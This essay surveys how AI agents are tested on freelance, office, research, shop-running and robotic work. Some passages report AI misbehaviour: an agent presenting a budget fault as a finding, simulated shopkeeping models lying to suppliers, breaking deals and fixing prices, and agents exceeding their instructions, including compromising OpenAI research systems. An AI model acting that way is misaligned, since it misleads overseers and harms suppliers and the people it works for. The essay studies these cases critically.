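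The judges agreed with each other 94.4 per cent of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it seems, because nearly every project failed. Two people who each passed a random 3 per cent of the projects would agree about as often. The rechecks are better evidence. The researchers reviewed every pass again, and two of them re-examined a sample of 50 projects and found no work that the judges had wrongly failed.

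The human baseline is a more serious weakness. The professional scores 100 per cent by definition, because their work sets the standard. Nobody gave the same briefs to a second freelancer, who might well have fallen short of the first on many of them. Outsiders can't check much, since only 10 of the 240 projects are public. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, a page in its benchmark directory, lists the verdict on the test as "Not enough info".

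The choice of projects also affects the score. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to a client or working in a team, which probably makes the index easier than freelance work as a whole. They also left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and this makes the index harder.

### A ring, from brief to verdict

One client had an engagement ring with a rectangular emerald-cut stone and wanted the same ring with a marquise-cut stone, which is a pointed oval. The client supplied a photograph and a table of specifications, and asked for a new 3D model and photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold. An agent had to work out the ring's shape from the photograph, build it in a design program, adapt the setting to a stone with two points, and produce the pictures.

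The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compares three models' attempts at a ring design with the professional's. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier models had, but on closer inspection the prongs that hold the stone were simple rounded shapes that looked like minimal effort, so the ring was not acceptable as finished work. It might still have passed a checklist, since it had the right stone and metals and included a 3D model.

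### From 2.5 to 15.8 per cent

Manus, the best agent at launch, passed six projects, mostly cheap ones, worth $1,720 out of a total of about $144,000. Many of the failures were crude. Across the agents tested, 36 per cent of the deliverables were incomplete, 18 per cent had corrupt or unusable files, 15 per cent were inconsistent, and 46 per cent were of poor quality. One agent handed in an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In another case, a house looked different from one view to the next. The agents did best at sound editing, logos and advertisements, written reports, and code for interactive charts.

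The table shows how the record has changed. The numbers of projects follow from the published percentages.

| Agent | Projects passed, of 240 | Automation rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8 |

The first published figure for Fable 5 was 16.1 per cent, later revised to 15.8 per cent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the judges had seen only 218 of its projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The Center for AI Safety has not explained the revision, but 16.1 per cent is 35 passes out of 218 and 15.8 per cent is 38 out of 240, so the judges probably finished the remaining 22 projects later and passed three.

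Better models account for only part of the rise, because the conditions also became more generous. In 2025, an attempt cost $2.34 on average, and agents that operated a screen usually had an hour. The three newest models in the table had up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and a second agent to criticise their work. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. This seems a fairer test of what the models can do, but nobody knows how Manus or Opus 4.6 would have done with the same help.

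Neither organisation seems to have published a result for any model later than Fable 5, so the index has no scores for GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2. Because the record was rising fast, the best agents in December 2026 could probably score well above 15.8 per cent.

### Longer projects were no harder

Researchers often summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can reliably complete, measured by how long they take people. The method assumes that work that takes people longer is harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety tested this by grouping the projects by how long the professionals had taken. Each model's success stayed level or rose slightly as the hours increased.

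This is surprising, because a longer job offers more chances to make a mistake. The likely explanation is that the time a person needs is a poor measure of how many steps an AI has to get right. Across a mix of 23 fields, the kind of work matters more than its length. Digital art and programming can take a person hours, but current models often finish them in minutes. Transcribing music or play-testing a fast computer game is quick for a skilled person, but models still couldn't do either.

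Within a single field, longer projects may still be harder, and the Center for AI Safety accepts that they are in programming. The number of passes is also small. If Fable 5's 38 passes were spread evenly over four groups of 60 projects, each group would have nine or ten, and chance could easily shift a group's pass rate by five percentage points. The result is therefore strong evidence against a steep decline in pass rates as projects get longer, but not against a gentle one.

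### When an AI judges the work

Human judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI agent. This agent opened both versions of a project in real programs, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers set its strictness so that it passed about as much work from four earlier models as people had. They then used it on two newer models, with these results in per cent:

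| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3 | about 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 | 17.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 | 18.8 |

The AI judge overstated GPT-5.5's success by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by a factor of 2.3. It ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.90. But its absolute scores put GPT-5.5 ahead of where human judges later put Fable 5.

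A bathroom project shows how the AI judge can go wrong. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan with dimensions, some layout options, and realistic pictures of the new bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. A person who opens the model sees this at once. The judge can't reliably operate the 3D program, a weakness it shares with the agents it marks, so it sees only the attractive picture. The calibration probably made this worse, because a tidy appearance was a better sign of good work when most failures were crude.

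Other tests have found similar problems with AI judges. In *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on decisions company executives make, an AI judge's marks correlated well with people's but were too high for the best models and too low for the worst. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) compares AI marks for patent drafts with a patent attorney's. The correlation was 0.72 overall but only 0.10 for the strength of the claims, which define what a patent protects. The disagreement was worse in *LitReview Arena* (2026), where experts ranked literature reviews written by people first, while the AI judge placed them far below GPT-5.2's.

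One encouraging result comes from *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), in which an AI judge agreed with individual experts on 68 per cent of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on only 58 per cent. The test used just ten pairs of research reports, all written by AI. Choosing the better of two AI reports is easier than judging AI work against a professional's. On the evidence so far, AI judges are useful for ranking AI systems against each other but not for deciding whether a system has matched a professional.

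This also makes the work harder to train for, since a model trained on the bathroom judge's scores could earn reward by producing convincing fakes. Mathematics can avoid this problem by using Lean, a program that checks the logic of formal proofs.

### Epoch AI's own office work

High benchmark scores had stopped being a reliable sign of usable work well before these trials. OpenAI's GDPval compares AI output with experts' work on realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity with the experts soon after the test appeared, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. It argues that this is because a benchmark has to use clean, closed tasks that testers can mark quickly, while most jobs include a lot of other work.

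Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher, tried three of his own tasks in February 2026, and AI failed them all. One agent rebuilt an interactive economic model, but its version, though it looked good, gave very different forecasts from the original. Another wrote an article with so many small errors that, after about forty comments, Ho would rather have started from scratch. A third copied an article onto a newsletter site but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

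Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would have. It had one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

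In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, with work that met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. The models did best at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worst at tasks that called for judgement.

Hong and colleagues count a score of 65 per cent as a failure. The requirements that a model meets may be the easy ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research topics but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run. Somebody also has to find the requirements that the model missed. Epoch would have rejected every one of these pieces of work, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it.

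Astra's pilot experiment shows why finding the faults can take the most work. In this small trial of several AI models, Astra set too low a token budget, the limit on how much text each model could write. As a result, 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. A careful researcher would have raised the limit and repeated those runs, but Astra reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

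People make this kind of mistake too, as Apple's researchers did when the solutions to their largest tower puzzles needed more text than the models could write. Lean would reject a false step in a proof, but experiments have no equivalent check to catch a researcher who mistakes an equipment fault for a result. Anyone who read Astra's report without checking the runs would have believed something false.

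Epoch's trial originally included making a basic chart, but the researchers dropped the task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work, which is the clearest case in either trial of a task passing from people to AI. If testers remove each task that AI masters, as Epoch did with charts and the Remote Labor Index did with content writing, the average score will understate how much work AI can do.

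In November, two newer models topped Epoch's index of benchmark results. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both and four other models on Epoch's tasks, and none of the six met the employee standard.

Eleven tasks from one small research organisation can't represent all office work, and the people who set the standard were assessing possible replacements for themselves. Allowing only one attempt is also stricter than what employees face, because most offices expect a first draft to need comments. In February, Ho made forty comments and still didn't get an acceptable article, but he was using a much older model. It would be useful to know how much a round of feedback helps the new ones.

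### Five causes of failure

Unfinished or unprofessional work can have several causes, and they differ in how easily developers can remove them.

Clumsy handling of software is the weakness improving fastest. In 2025, GPT-5 did slightly better on freelance projects when it typed commands than when it used a screen and mouse. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes. Mantell and Stewart describe a similar improvement in the card game Slay the Spire, which the models play by clicking on the screen. In the spring, the best models had trouble winning at all, but by October Astra was winning 98 per cent of games at the basic difficulty.

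Perception is harder to separate from the harness. In *Claude Fable 5.2 for Designers*, Zieminski (2026), a professional builder of AI products, gave the model seven design briefs. It draws by writing code, placing each shape by its coordinates without seeing the picture. Sending back one screenshot fixed most of the mistakes, so a harness that does this automatically would remove much of the problem. But the model could review only still frames of an animation, and more screenshots would not fully fix that. This is one person's test, though it fits the earlier failures at music and fast games.

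Lack of taste may be the hardest cause to fix. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but still crammed too much information into a graph, while Epoch's own designer drew a clean, simple one. The ring's prongs are a similar failure. Taste is also hard for a program to score, so reinforcement learning helps less with it.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents were also too optimistic about their own work and rarely looked at it critically, so it added the second agent. That agent opens the files, takes screenshots and sends the work back until it approves the result or the money runs out. This improved the results, although the Center for AI Safety doesn't say by how much. A critic can't find every mistake, because it needs the same perception and software skills as the worker and will approve any misunderstanding it shares, such as Astra's about the missing answers.

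Missing context, the last cause, explains little about the freelance projects, because the researchers made sure each brief and its files contained what an agent needed. It matters more in an office. Ho thought Claude's article suffered partly because Claude didn't know his preferences, and Epoch's later trial gave each model only what a new employee would start with. A new employee learns the rest over the following weeks. Neither trial ran long enough to show whether an agent would do the same, and current models have little capacity for lasting learning.

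Mollick finds the remaining weaknesses of Fable 5.2 harder to describe than those of earlier models. Poor taste and judgement are harder to describe than corrupt files, so his observation suggests that they cause a larger share of failures than they did in 2025.

### Whether partial success should count

However, work can be useful without being finished. A floor plan with one wrong measurement may fail as a commission but still save an architect a day. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of long professional tasks, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as passing 45.9 per cent of the tasks but scoring 77.4 per cent when partial success counts. GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6 per cent and scores 73.1 per cent.

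The Remote Labor Index also has a finer measure, in which judges compare AI agents with each other. Each agent gets a rating on a scale where the professional has 1,000 and a gap of 400 means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated side. In 2025, the ratings ran from 411 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 509 for Manus, and newer models generally did better than older ones even when nearly all of their work failed. But the ratings don't measure how much time a failed attempt would save, which is the main point of the objection.

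Suppose that a freelancer has a project that takes *h* hours, and first lets an agent try it. Checking the result takes *c* hours. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, and a failed attempt still saves her a share *s* of the work. On average the project will then take her:

c + (1 − p) × (1 − s) × h

For a ten-hour project with one hour of checking, an agent as good as Fable 5 (*p* = 0.158) reduces the time to 9.4 hours if its failures are worthless, and to 5.2 hours if each failed attempt still does half the work. With Manus, if failures are worthless, she would need 10.8 hours, which is longer than doing the project herself. The value of a failed attempt therefore matters more here than the success rate, and neither trial measured it. That value can be negative, as it would be for someone who believed Astra's pilot experiment. Checking may also take more than an hour. The index's judges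 took 11.4 minutes on average, but they had a professional's finished version to compare against.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to use these scores to predict how useful AI will be to people who check its work. It applies much less to general AI, which has to complete work without somebody there to repair it. A strict pass mark is right for judging general AI, provided that testers hold people to it too. The partial scores are more informative about future progress. If an agent meets three quarters of the requirements but passes fewer than half of the tasks, many of its failures are probably near misses, and a modest gain in reliability would turn a good number of these into passes.

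## Agents left to work alone on research and in a shop

The freelance and office trials tested whether an agent could finish a job that somebody else had defined, but an agent can have more autonomy than that. An agent told to order 40 cans of cola has an assigned task, which ends when the cans arrive. An agent told to run a shop at a profit has an open-ended goal, because it must decide whether cola is worth stocking and the work has no set end. An agent chooses its own goals if it concludes that the building needs a repair service more than a shop.

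By late 2026, agents working without help were finishing almost half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's staff gave them. Agents running small businesses had gone from losing money to making it, though in one simulation the winning agent made its money partly by lying. There is little evidence yet that agents can choose worthwhile goals.

### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons, the lengths of task that agents can complete. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

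p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds at 80 per cent of three-hour tasks and a third of 24-hour tasks.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. The people it times are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. An experienced member of the team might need much less.

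In 2025, METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Progress then sped up. In January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at about five hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

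The 12-hour estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, had often guessed their lengths instead of timing people, and found that the newest models passed most of the tasks that were left. It now warns that estimates above 16 hours from that set are unreliable. In November it released a new version with far longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The title of METR's own account (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". A horizon of well over a day is therefore plausible for the strongest models of December 2026 on tasks of this kind, but a precise figure would mean little.

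The same proportional increase in the time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

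### Small errors and the value of catching them

If an agent makes a fatal mistake at each step with probability e, the number of steps at which it has an even chance of finishing is:

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69 ÷ e

An error rate of 1 per cent gives 69 steps, and halving the error rate doubles the number of steps. But a mistake causes failure only if nobody repairs it. If the agent makes mistakes at a rate e and repairs a share c of them, the rate of unrepaired mistakes is e × (1 − c). The table keeps e at 1 per cent and changes only c.

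| Share of mistakes repaired | Steps with an even chance of finishing | Chance of finishing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 138 | 8% |
| 90% | 693 | 61% |
| 95% | 1,386 | 78% |
| 99% | 6,931 | 95% |

Near the bottom of the table, a small change in c makes a large difference to the length of job an agent can handle. An agent that repaired 96 per cent of its mistakes instead of 90 could handle jobs two and a half times as long, about the ratio between the estimates for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. METR's paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools.

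The sum leaves out mistakes that can't be repaired, such as paying a fraudulent supplier. To avoid these, an agent has to recognise which steps to check beforehand. The sum also leaves out the many failures that have nothing to do with accumulated slips. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, it would have failed all six attempts on only one task in 64. GPT-5 seems to have lacked knowledge or skills that many of these tasks needed, and better checking alone would not have supplied them.

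### Research tasks at OpenAI

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program marks most of them. OpenAI has data on messier work, the requests its research staff make of their coding agents every day. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

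Success rates varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for inference and serving, which means running a finished model for its users. OpenAI did not give these two figures for tasks of equal length, so part of the gap may be that monitoring jobs are shorter. Monitoring would also suit an agent because it can watch a set of numbers without tiring and report when one looks wrong. Serving code has to be correct and fast on a large number of machines, and a fault may appear only under heavy use.

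Persistence no longer seems to be the main obstacle. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, describes a main agent that ran 20 to 50 others at once, watched its own experiments, and stopped and restarted them in waves. Its writers compare this to a junior engineer's job and say one project cost them about $100 over two days. They are enthusiasts, and OpenAI gave them generous trial access, but they are describing practical work.

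### How OpenAI counted

OpenAI described its method in an earlier report from September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). It used an AI classifier to assess from session records whether the agents had succeeded at each task. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. It used an updated method to compare March and October, so the September and November figures may not match.

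OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to give the agents, and the company warned that their choices may have changed between March and October. If staff had learned what agents are good at, the success rate would have risen even without any improvement in the agents. But OpenAI also wrote in September that staff were delegating higher-level work more often, and harder requests within each band would have hidden some of the progress. Nobody can tell which effect was larger without results on the same tasks at both dates. Still, a doubling in seven months is too big to attribute entirely to better delegation, given how much the models improved on fixed tests over the same period.

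Leaving out the uncertain cases probably makes the agents look better than they are, because agents also do badly at work whose results are hard to judge. Using an AI as the judge may have the same effect, as it did with the freelance projects. OpenAI's classifier had an easier task, though, because it is clearer whether a program runs or crashes than whether a drawing of a bathroom is right.

A human baseline would help most, because some requests are vague and others turn out to be impossible. If a capable colleague, given the same instructions and not allowed to ask questions, finished 70 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, then 46 per cent would look rather good.

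OpenAI's staff evidently value agents that fail at about half of their tasks. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". These opinions are compatible if agents do a lot of useful work that somebody then has to sort through. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

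Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, though some of the underlying ratings come from Claude itself. In an outside review, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance explained most of the increase. This finding is better evidence than any count of tasks because it concerns what the work achieved. But METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR had found most informative.

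### Twelve minutes or a day

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), Ramez Naam argues that data from inside AI companies discredits the famous charts. He compares time horizons at 80 per cent reliability instead of 50. Extrapolating from METR's measurements, he gets 26.7 hours for the best models of September. That is 133 times his central estimate for tasks inside OpenAI, so that estimate must be about 12 minutes.

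Naam's figure of twelve minutes is consistent with agents finishing almost half of three-hour tasks. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours are taken as the middles of OpenAI's two bands, fitting METR's curve to the October figures of 46 and 35 per cent gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80 per cent horizon is close to Naam's figure, though two points are a weak basis for a curve.

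This is because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so it reaches 80 per cent only on very short tasks. If errors accumulated at a constant rate, an agent that finished 46 per cent of tasks of one length would finish 21 per cent of tasks twice as long (0.46 × 0.46 = 0.21). OpenAI's agents finished 35 per cent. Length matters less than this calculation predicts, as the Center for AI Safety also found with freelance projects, and other differences between tasks matter more.

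An 80 per cent horizon is also a misleading measure for everyday requests. If one request in five were impossible, or too vague for anyone to fulfil, even a perfect agent could not succeed at more than 80 per cent of them, and its horizon would be close to zero. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he has received. METR removes such tasks from its test, so part of the reason its horizons are longer has nothing to do with the agents.

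Naam is right that nobody should read METR's chart as a forecast of when AI will do a month of ordinary office work alone. METR agrees, and warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and that agents do markedly worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. But his title goes too far, because the chart measures something narrower than many readers suppose, and the trend in that measure has held up.

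### A shop in the lunchroom

Running a business is a better test of an open-ended goal. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings, let a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet named Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which told Claudius to "generate profits" from the shop and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack. Andon Labs staff did the physical work, such as restocking.

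Claudius lost money. It was good at finding suppliers, and quickly located two sellers of a Dutch speciality that had been requested. It was much worse at saying no, and employees talked it into selling goods at a substantial loss, most famously cubes of the metal tungsten. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* adds that Claudius repeatedly set the wrong prices and made up an account on Venmo, a payment app. On 1 April it insisted that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer, and sent anxious messages to the building's security staff. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

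The customers were unusual, since many worked at an AI company and enjoyed seeing what they could get away with. An ordinary shop would have had fewer customers who wanted tungsten. But every shopkeeper has to deal with customers who ask for discounts, and refusing any one request didn't require much intelligence. Claudius failed to stick to its purpose while being agreeable to one person after another, which suggests that training a model to be helpful in conversation can make it a poor shopkeeper.

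Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a second attempt, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The company gave Claudius software to track customers, revised its instructions, and added other agents, one of which acted as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London. According to Anthropic, weeks with a negative profit margin "were largely eliminated". The Decoder reports that the agents could still be manipulated, made legal errors, and tended to be too friendly without strict guidelines.

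This was a real improvement within a year, but its cause is uncertain. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that Anthropic introduced the new model, instructions, tools and roles together. Better software may have helped as much as a better model, since an agent that can look up what an item cost is less likely to sell it at a loss.

Andon Labs has continued to have agents run real businesses. By August 2025 its agents were running seven vending machines in the offices of several AI companies, and it has since put agents called Luna and Mona in charge of shops. The news aggregator Distill Intelligence reports that Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and several business deals, and lost money on one event in exchange for publicity. These results are still weak evidence of whether the latest models can run a shop well, because the sales figure doesn't show whether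 Mona made a profit, and the publicity could be a good reason for the loss or just an excuse.

### A simulated year of trading

A trial in a real shop is slow, gives only one noisy result and can't be rerun, so Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business. In the second version, as Epoch AI describes it, a model runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is the average of five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds products by searching the internet and negotiates with suppliers by email, and some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or switch the goods. Sales depend on the price, season, weather and day of the week. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, far more than fit in the agent's 69,000-token context, so it has to rely on notes and reminders.

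In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines on a simulated street and let them email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. If it started with the usual $500, it made about $29 a day. An agent that lost track of its stock or suppliers for long could hardly have earned that much, so the confusion that ruined Claudius's work in the spring seems to have gone, at least in a business this simple.

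The typical faults of 2026 were different. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, more than either competitor, and lied to suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Newer models also did not always earn more. Distill Intelligence reports that Claude Fable 5 underperformed, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs.

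The simulation is easier than real business in one respect. Patel doubted that current training could teach skills whose results arrive slowly and only once, but a developer can replay the simulated year as often as it likes. The score also counts only money. A real owner whose manager lied to suppliers would probably lose some of them and might face a lawsuit over the price-fixing. If the simulated suppliers are too forgiving, part of the $11,182 is profit a real shop would not have made.

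The models may have behaved this way because they recognised that they were in a game and played to win, as people do in Monopoly. That would be reassuring about their character, but the test would then be weak evidence of how they would run a real business. Comparing how often the same model breaks its word in the simulation and in a real shop would help to settle this.

### When to ask and where to stop

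More persistence would have made both Claudius and Opus 5 worse. Claudius needed better judgement about when to consult someone, and Opus 5 needed limits that its instructions did not state.

Asking takes up people's time, so an agent should ask only when the expected loss from a mistake is greater than the time a check would take. Suppose that an agent has repaired a piece of software. An engineer would need five minutes to check the repair, and a fault would lose the team a working day, or 480 minutes. The agent should ask if the chance of a fault is more than 5 ÷ 480, or about 1 per cent. If a fault would lose the team only ten minutes, the agent should go ahead unless the chance is above one half. To apply this rule, the agent has to know how often it is wrong and how much damage it could do. An agent that is too optimistic about its own work, as the freelance agents were, will ask too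 rarely.

In an example from Anthropic, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then rightly asked an engineer whether to put it into use. A crude measure of autonomy would count that question against Claude. Tests of autonomy ought to count researchers' corrections separately from their answers to sensible questions. A useful test would include some jobs that nobody could do properly without asking, and mark an agent down for guessing.

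Keeping agents within their limits is a harder problem. In 2026, agents repeatedly exceeded their instructions, including at OpenAI, where some of them compromised the company's own research systems. This is partly a side effect of the ability to recover from mistakes, which makes long tasks possible. An agent that recovers well looks for another way whenever something blocks it. It should do that when a file won't open because a program has crashed, but it should stop when it doesn't have permission to read the file. Both problems appear as error messages, and training that rewards only finished work will favour an agent that treats them alike.

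Autonomy, as defined at the start, means pursuing a goal within the limits set, so an agent that gets its results by breaking those limits has not passed the test. The definition includes obedience as well as ability because an employer who has to watch an agent all day in case it breaks something can't leave it to work alone, which is the point of having an autonomous one. On raw ability alone, a system that broke into a computer to finish its work could fairly be said to have shown, if anything, too much autonomy.

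### Evidence of choosing well

Some jobs, such as directing a laboratory or starting a company, require people to set their own goals. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. Very little of what the company's agents wrote between January and August was high-level planning. This reflects what the staff asked for, and the agents may have been able to do more.

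METR has tested this ability more directly. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, as its own researchers do, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judging what is worth doing or believing, with no program to confirm the answer. It would help to have the same staff judge designs by experienced people, since most research ideas are poor whoever has them. Even so, producing no useful designs is a poor result for models that were proving famous conjectures at the time.

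There is one sign that agents are starting to contribute research ideas. OpenAI's interviewees credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped to generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed within months. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. However, recollections of who thought of what are unreliable even among human colleagues, and "helped to generate" could mean anything from making a decisive suggestion to providing a useful summary.

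A model can write a thousand proposals overnight, and a few will be good by luck, so a better test would measure whether it can pick out the good ones in advance, separately from whether it can produce them. A company could ask a model and several experienced researchers to pick ten projects each from the same pool of proposals, then carry out all of these and ten picked at random, without telling the teams who had chosen what. Outside experts would judge the results. If the model's projects did better than the random ones and as well as the researchers', the model would have shown that it can choose worthwhile goals, at least in that field.

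The random projects are essential, because without them a good result might only show that the pool was good. The model should also be free to drop a project halfway and explain why, since knowing when to give up is a large part of choosing well. Such a trial could take a decade in medicine or politics, but many machine learning experiments finish in days or weeks, and the large AI companies already run many of them.

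## Robots in unfamiliar places

Claudius could run its shop only because people stocked the shelves. A robot that had to do such physical work itself would face a hard problem. Gunz (2026), in *The robot coffee test*, recalls that Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, predicted in 2007 that robots would never be able to make a cup of coffee. The website Charcoal Design quotes him: "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never".

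Taken literally, the prediction has failed. SciTechDaily shows a robot from the University of Edinburgh pouring water from a kettle into a cup. Roboticists now use a harder version, the coffee test. The Queensland Brain Institute describes it as a test in which a robot has to enter a house it has never seen and make a cup of coffee.

The robot has to find the kitchen and guess which cupboard holds the mugs. It has to open the cupboard without knowing how the door works, then operate a coffee machine it has never used. If there is no milk, it has to decide whether to serve the coffee black or ask. The test requires flexibility, autonomy and reasoning together, plus accurate vision and a steady grip. Some mistakes, such as dropping a mug, can't be undone.

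### Why easy things are hard

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. The Queensland Brain Institute gives turning on a tap and folding a towel as examples of this difficulty. It thinks the problem is that robots are bad at making sense of the world rather than that their hardware is inadequate, since Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot is agile enough for housework.

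Moravec himself attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is very recent. People find walking effortless and algebra hard because they have excellent machinery for walking but not for algebra. Another explanation is that people can't say how they do things like keeping hold of a wet glass, so nobody can write down rules for them as a programmer can for chess.

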